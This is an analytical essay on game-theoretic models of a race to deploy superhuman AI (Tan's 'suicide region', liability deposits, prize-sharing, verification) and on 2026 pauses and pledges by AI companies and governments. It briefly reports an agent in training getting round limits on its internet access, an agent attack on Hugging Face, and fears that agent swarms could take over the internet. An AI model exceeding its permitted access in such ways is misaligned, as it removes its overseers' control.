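Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. David Tan is a finance scholar who studies a race that is already under way, in which two countries each decide when to deploy a superhuman AI. Let V be the value of the system, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of building it, and D what a catastrophe would cost each country. The loser gets a share S of the value. Deploying first and coming second are then worth:

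First = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both countries suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels when a country compares them. A country prefers to deploy first once V exceeds:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The cost of a catastrophe, D, isn't in this formula. Suppose the system has an 85 percent chance of being safe, building it costs $1 trillion, a catastrophe would cost each country $100 trillion, and the country that loses the race gets nothing. Each country will want to deploy first once the system's value, V, reaches about $1.2 trillion, even though deploying doesn't have a positive expected return until V reaches about $18.8 trillion.

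Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At a value of $10 trillion, for example, a country expects to lose $7.5 trillion by deploying first, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose $15 trillion by coming second. If a catastrophe cost ten times as much, the lower limit would stay at $1.2 trillion and the upper limit would rise to about $178 trillion. Countries would be no less willing to deploy, and they would do so at an expected loss over a far wider range of values.

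Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The destruction a nuclear war would cause is therefore a reason to wait rather than strike, and the more destructive the war would be, the more it deters. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for general readers, which concludes that mutual destruction becomes "merely a baseline condition" in the AI race.

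### Does one country's pause make anyone safer?

Tan agrees with Roussel and colleagues that both countries would suffer from a loss of control. They disagree because they assume different things about what happens when one country waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so waiting makes no one safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses may still win, in which case no disaster occurs. With equal countries and the values used above, the total risk is 15 percent if both race, about 12.3 percent if one pauses, and zero if both pause. Racing therefore increases a country's own risk, and a bigger catastrophe gives it more reason not to race.

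The exact cancellation is fragile. Tan himself shows that it fails if a country thinks it is more careful than its rival. With no share for the loser, the value at which it deploys becomes:

(I − D(own π − rival's π)) / own π

If a country thinks its own system would be 90 percent safe and its rival's only 85 percent, the minimum value that justifies deployment in the example falls below zero, so the country should deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying first. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. The same formula can also favour waiting. If the country's own hasty system would be only 85 percent safe, while the rival would take longer and reach 90 percent, the country should wait until the value was about $7 trillion instead of $1.2 trillion. In that case, a larger D would make it wait longer.

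The comparison between first and second also leaves out a better outcome, in which neither country deploys and both get zero. At a value of $10 trillion, a country that was sure its rival would never deploy would choose not to deploy either, because deploying would bring an expected loss of $7.5 trillion. Countries inside the suicide region therefore face something very like a trust dilemma, and an agreement could help if each believed the other would keep it. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in a trust dilemma it can be enough to change what each country expects the other to do.

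V keeps growing, however, and once it passes $18.8 trillion, deploying pays even if the rival would have waited. Each country can foresee this and will want to act just before the other does. That makes the date earlier, and the same reasoning then applies to the new date. To prevent this, either an agreement has to cover what happens once the system is valuable enough to tempt everyone, or safety research has to remove the danger before then.

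According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that joint restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The countries in that report can still choose whether to race, and Tan says he is describing a later stage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

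Timing explains much of the difference. If two projects are weeks from deployment and nothing can stop one of them, Tan's assumption is about right for the other. A government deciding whether to begin a crash programme is closer to the situation Roussel and colleagues describe, because its decision can affect how fast its rival goes. Still, in their model, a pause by one of two equal countries cuts the risk by less than 3 percentage points, close to the zero Tan assumes. Nearly all the benefit comes when the second country pauses too.

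They also lead to opposite predictions about a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that most people survive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an accident that raised both countries' estimate of C from 1 to 2 would turn Preemption into Trust, making an agreement possible. Tan expects the race to continue unless the accident leads governments to change the payoffs. He expects an accident to speed up the race if each country thinks it is the more careful one.

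### Making the winner pay, or paying the loser

Tan's first remedy is a liability that falls only on the country that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. The country would post a deposit before deploying and get it back once the system proved safe. In the example, a deposit of $10 trillion would raise the value at which a country deploys from $1.2 trillion to about $2.9 trillion. To make the country wait until the two countries together expected to gain, at about $36.5 trillion, the deposit would have to be twice D, or $200 trillion. Tan accepts that nobody could post this much, and thinks liability would work best against disasters that people survive.

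In his formula, a country loses its deposit only if the system fails, but his text proposes taking the deposit from anyone who deploys without a safety certificate, whatever happens next. If the loss were certain, a much smaller deposit of $30 trillion would deter a country equally well in this example. That is still about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, and a country that expected to rule the world might be willing to pay it.

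The other remedy is prize-sharing, a commitment that the winner will pass part of the gains to the losers. Its effect in the example is very uneven:

| Loser's share of the value | Value at which a country deploys first |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 trillion |
| 10 percent | $1.5 trillion |
| 25 percent | $2.4 trillion |
| 40 percent | $5.9 trillion |
| 48.4 percent | $36.5 trillion |

The suicide region disappears only when the loser gets 48.4 percent, almost an equal split. If the loser gets less, there is still a prize for coming first, and a country weighs that prize only against the $1 trillion cost of building the system, because the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. Tan offers the Windfall Clause as a model, but the clause takes a much smaller share of profits unless they are extremely large. It also sends the money to people in general, and only a share that a rival government received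 itself would deter that government.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, letting the loser keep 30 percent halved the lower threshold. Modest sharing helps more in this model than in the other because fear of catastrophe is already holding the countries back. In both models, the share has to include whatever the loser was afraid of losing, so money from the winner won't be enough if the loser feared for its independence.

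Liability and compulsory sharing both need somebody who can make a superpower pay. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a scheme that AI developers would join voluntarily. A matchmaker would find pairs of developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries, arrange the deal, and charge a fee. It would spend the fees on alignment research, which would make deployment safer and so shrink the suicide region. (A Pigouvian fee is one that charges people for the harm they do to others.)

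Suppose two developers could gain $10 billion by cooperating, but would spend $7 billion finding the right assets to share, drawing up contracts and checking on each other. If a matchmaker did this work for $4 billion, they would split $6 billion instead of $3 billion. The matchmaker would exclude any developer that bypassed it, which would be a serious loss because there are only a few leading companies.

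Cooperation also speeds up the race, so the fee has to cover the extra danger. If the deal raised the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, a fee that covered the harm would be $100 billion. That is ten times what the developers would gain, so they wouldn't sign. A lower fee would attract them but wouldn't cover all of the harm.

Kapelko acknowledges another weakness, which is that some alignment research also makes AI more capable. If too much of the money went to such research, the fund would speed up the race more than it improved safety, and raising more money wouldn't help. The scheme also can't close the suicide region if the winner takes everything, unless deployment becomes perfectly safe. With a 10 percent share for the loser and the costs used above, Kapelko's condition requires the chance of disaster to fall to about one in 800. A fund that achieved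 this would have more or less solved the alignment problem, which would matter much more than the change in the countries' incentives.

### What inspectors would need to show

In a trust dilemma, countries can restrain themselves without any change in the payoffs, if each has enough reason to believe the other is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises could provide that assurance, because no penalty for breaking one would be large enough to deter a country that thinks its survival is at stake. They are more hopeful about verification, which lets each side see whether the other is keeping the agreement.

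The quality of verification needed depends on the payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal countries, a country with a C of 5 should pause if it is at least 20 percent sure that its rival will, while a country with a C of 2 needs to be 79 percent sure. Persuading governments that loss of control would be terrible therefore also lowers the level of certainty that inspectors must provide.

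Inspection can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the rival country can respond in time. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a country gets 3 by keeping the agreement, 4 by cheating undetected, and 2 if its rival finds out and races too. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of going undetected is above one half.

Arms control is nonetheless rare. One explanation, which Katzke and Futerman cite from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI in general, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty on all AI to work.

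Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. With present methods, a project to build one would need enormous data centres, which are visible by satellite, and nobody's army or economy would yet depend on the result. Governments could keep the computers that run their military AI at other sites, so inspectors would learn little about it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips could catch some of what satellites missed. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many small sites or to train with far fewer chips. A long pause would give researchers time to work out how to do both.

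Inspections could lead countries to cut safety, since Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals do this when they can see that they are close to each other. Ideally, inspectors could confirm that a country wasn't training a superintelligence without revealing how soon it could build one. But counting the chips in a data centre gives an inspector some information about both.

Tan expects verification to ease the pressure to race at first, but to make the end of the race more dangerous. If inspectors report that a rival is years away from deployment, the leader has time to work on safety. If they report that the leader is nearly ready, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. He therefore wants to pair inspection with prize-sharing, so that a country that learns it is about to lose still has a reason to wait. The two sides would have to agree on the terms while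 neither was close to winning, because a leader weeks from deployment would have little reason to offer them.

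## What companies and governments have done when asked to slow down

Models of an AI race require an estimate of how bad each side thinks losing control would be, and no president or chief executive publishes one. The best substitute is what they do when asked to slow down. A pause is stronger evidence of what a company or government believes if it requires a significant sacrifice and goes ahead whether or not rivals join in. Rivals also need a way to verify the pause, or they have little reason to respond.

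### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic had promised to stop developing stronger models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A selfish company that feared coming second would adopt the same policy, because only a company with a large lead can be careful without being overtaken. The new policy also makes a pause unlikely, because the leading American companies are usually close in capability.

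Around the same time, though, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is very critical of the company, quotes an October message in which Amodei said Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. If he is right, no other act of restraint described here set a company back more. But a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a late release may do little to slow the race.

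In June Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. The blog calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will never slow down. A company that wanted everyone to stop would make such an offer, but so would one that wanted to race and expected the others to refuse.

That autumn, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, and he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

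He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. The evaluators don't slow development, but without them nobody could tell whether a company that promised to slow down had done so.

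Amodei says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

### How his rivals answered

Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Common Dreams reports that he agreed with Amodei's essay within an hour and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but Musk made no commitment in his reply. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking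 for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Rendall and colleagues note that in August he had written about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His position makes sense if the main danger is a faulty product, because each company has its own reasons to fix its faults. It makes much less sense if the main danger is a disaster that would harm everyone, since the company responsible would bear only a small part of the harm.

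OpenAI has paused some work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

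OpenAI didn't make these pauses conditional on what its rivals did, and it lost time while Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 5.5. But it had a commercial reason to fix the fault, since few customers want an agent that breaks out of its limits. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI fears a superintelligence. According to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November, and Anthropic and Google also had new models out.

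### Six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and no incident had prompted it.

He considers this a substantial sacrifice. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

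The pause probably set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because it went on doing research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's smaller experiments continue, and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, models the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his model, the six-week pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low.

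Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants American law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates of the effect, if companies kept to the rule throughout, are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
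|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By these estimates, even the law Amodei wants would provide less than half of the shorter period he hopes for. Progress has also sped up. WPXI reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the earlier pace.

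Dozens of Anthropic engineers have also moved from making models more capable to alignment and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches points out that a major share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors may also have known about the delay already, since Anthropic's October prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business.

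The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, since a company that misleads investors in one can face legal action. Without it, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for when training would have started. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty with military secrets.

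OpenAI has suggested a measure that wouldn't require companies to let outsiders in. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models has improved during pretraining and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If every company reported it honestly, they could at least agree on what it would mean to slow down. But they would also learn how close their rivals were, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge leads close rivals to take more risk.

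Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would not constrain a company until it had built a system close to it.

Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first concerns rivals. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would reveal a lot about what he thinks Anthropic and the world stand to gain. If he would support one, a treaty that inspectors could verify should satisfy him. Otherwise, he must expect enough from building AI soon to justify the risk even without a race.

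### Signatures, a resignation and polls

Roussel and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people, including Musk, signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but no leading company paused. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't specify any action they should take.

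The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Amodei's September essay links to another appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", which has the same name as his plan.

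Most people give up little by signing a letter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up much more when he resigned in September and accused the laboratories of racing towards superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, and Anthropic's record share sale came two months later. His resignation is strong evidence that he believes what he said, but it can't show what most of the staff believe.

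Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, about 60 percent supported the six-month pause. These results would make sense if most citizens thought the gains would go to a few owners, but people who expected to share in the gains might also want to wait for a safer system. Respondents also give up nothing by answering a poll, and some might change their answer if they thought China would continue development anyway.

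### Washington and Beijing

When a reporter asked Trump on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down, he said America was ahead of China and should stay there. According to Common Dreams, he also complained about negative forces who bring up things that would never happen. The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

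If a catastrophe could never happen, Trump would be right to race in any of the models, because he would have no risk to weigh against the benefits of winning. So his refusal to slow down doesn't show that he would accept a large risk of extinction to beat China. He may just think the risk is tiny, in which case a frightening enough accident could change his mind.

On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors could make later promises easier to check, but the terms don't limit how fast a company can develop AI.

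Meanwhile, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. By the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, they had agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report mentions only AI.

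In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that they were still establishing the channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel requires very little of either country and doesn't slow AI development, though it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's AI attacked the other's computers. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to recognise the July attack as its own.

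Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. America also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese organisations through data centres abroad. Bessent said cooperation on safeguards wouldn't stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

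An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be harder than the Cold War nuclear treaties. One reason, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that AI is hard to count, unlike missiles and planes.

Slowing down would be easier if China weren't racing to build superintelligence. The best-known evidence that it is racing is an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, of a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this to argue that a pause by America alone would give China an enormous advantage. Wu's announcement shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but it doesn't establish what the Chinese government plans to do. The investment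 is also only about 6 percent of what Anthropic has committed to computing power.

China's chip purchases don't suggest an all-out race. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under American export licences, because they are trying to build their own. If Beijing expected somebody to win decisively within a year or two, it would presumably want every good chip it could get. Building a chip industry first makes more sense if it expects a long contest or wants to avoid depending on America.

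### Did the warning change anything?

Tan predicts that a warning shot won't stop a race unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild test of this, since nobody was hurt. Here is how the main acts of restraint in 2026 compare:

| Act | Cost | Depends on rivals? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | No | Partly, from release dates |
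| OpenAI pauses training | Some weeks, and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Mostly OpenAI's word |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators | Some risk to trade secrets | Not for Anthropic | Yes, as far as access allows |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A few days of progress, on Lifland's estimate | No | Mainly through the prospectus |
| Companies sign the White House accord | Little | No, but rivals signed too | Yes, if the auditors publish |
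| America and China plan an incident channel | Almost nothing | Yes | Only once someone uses it |

The pauses show that companies will give up some time without waiting for their rivals, but this is consistent with Tan's model. A company that wanted only to win could have done the same, because a pause shorter than its lead still leaves it first. Pausing can even make winning more valuable. In the earlier example of Tan's model, where a system is worth $10 trillion and a catastrophe costs each country $100 trillion, each percentage point of added safety is worth $1.1 trillion to the country that deploys first. A leader that is three months ahead should therefore use some of that time to improve safety before carrying on.

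A pause would count against Tan's prediction if the leader knew its rival would continue and the pause was long enough for the rival to overtake it. Nobody has done that. Governments haven't changed the payoffs much either, since the accord has no penalties and the law Amodei proposed hasn't been enacted.

Tan also expects an accident to speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Anthropic has sped up, but METR's researchers believe this is largely due to help from AI itself, which would have come without any accident. The attitude Tan worries about does seem common. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the heads of the leading laboratories don't trust one another with such power, and that each thinks only they can handle it well. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries when he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

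The same events also fit Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a warning shot makes an agreement possible by raising each side's estimate of the danger. After July the companies offered more restraint but made the largest parts of it conditional on what others did, as people in a trust dilemma do before they trust each other.

Lifland wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, America would still be ahead after a two-month pause, even if China refused to slow down.
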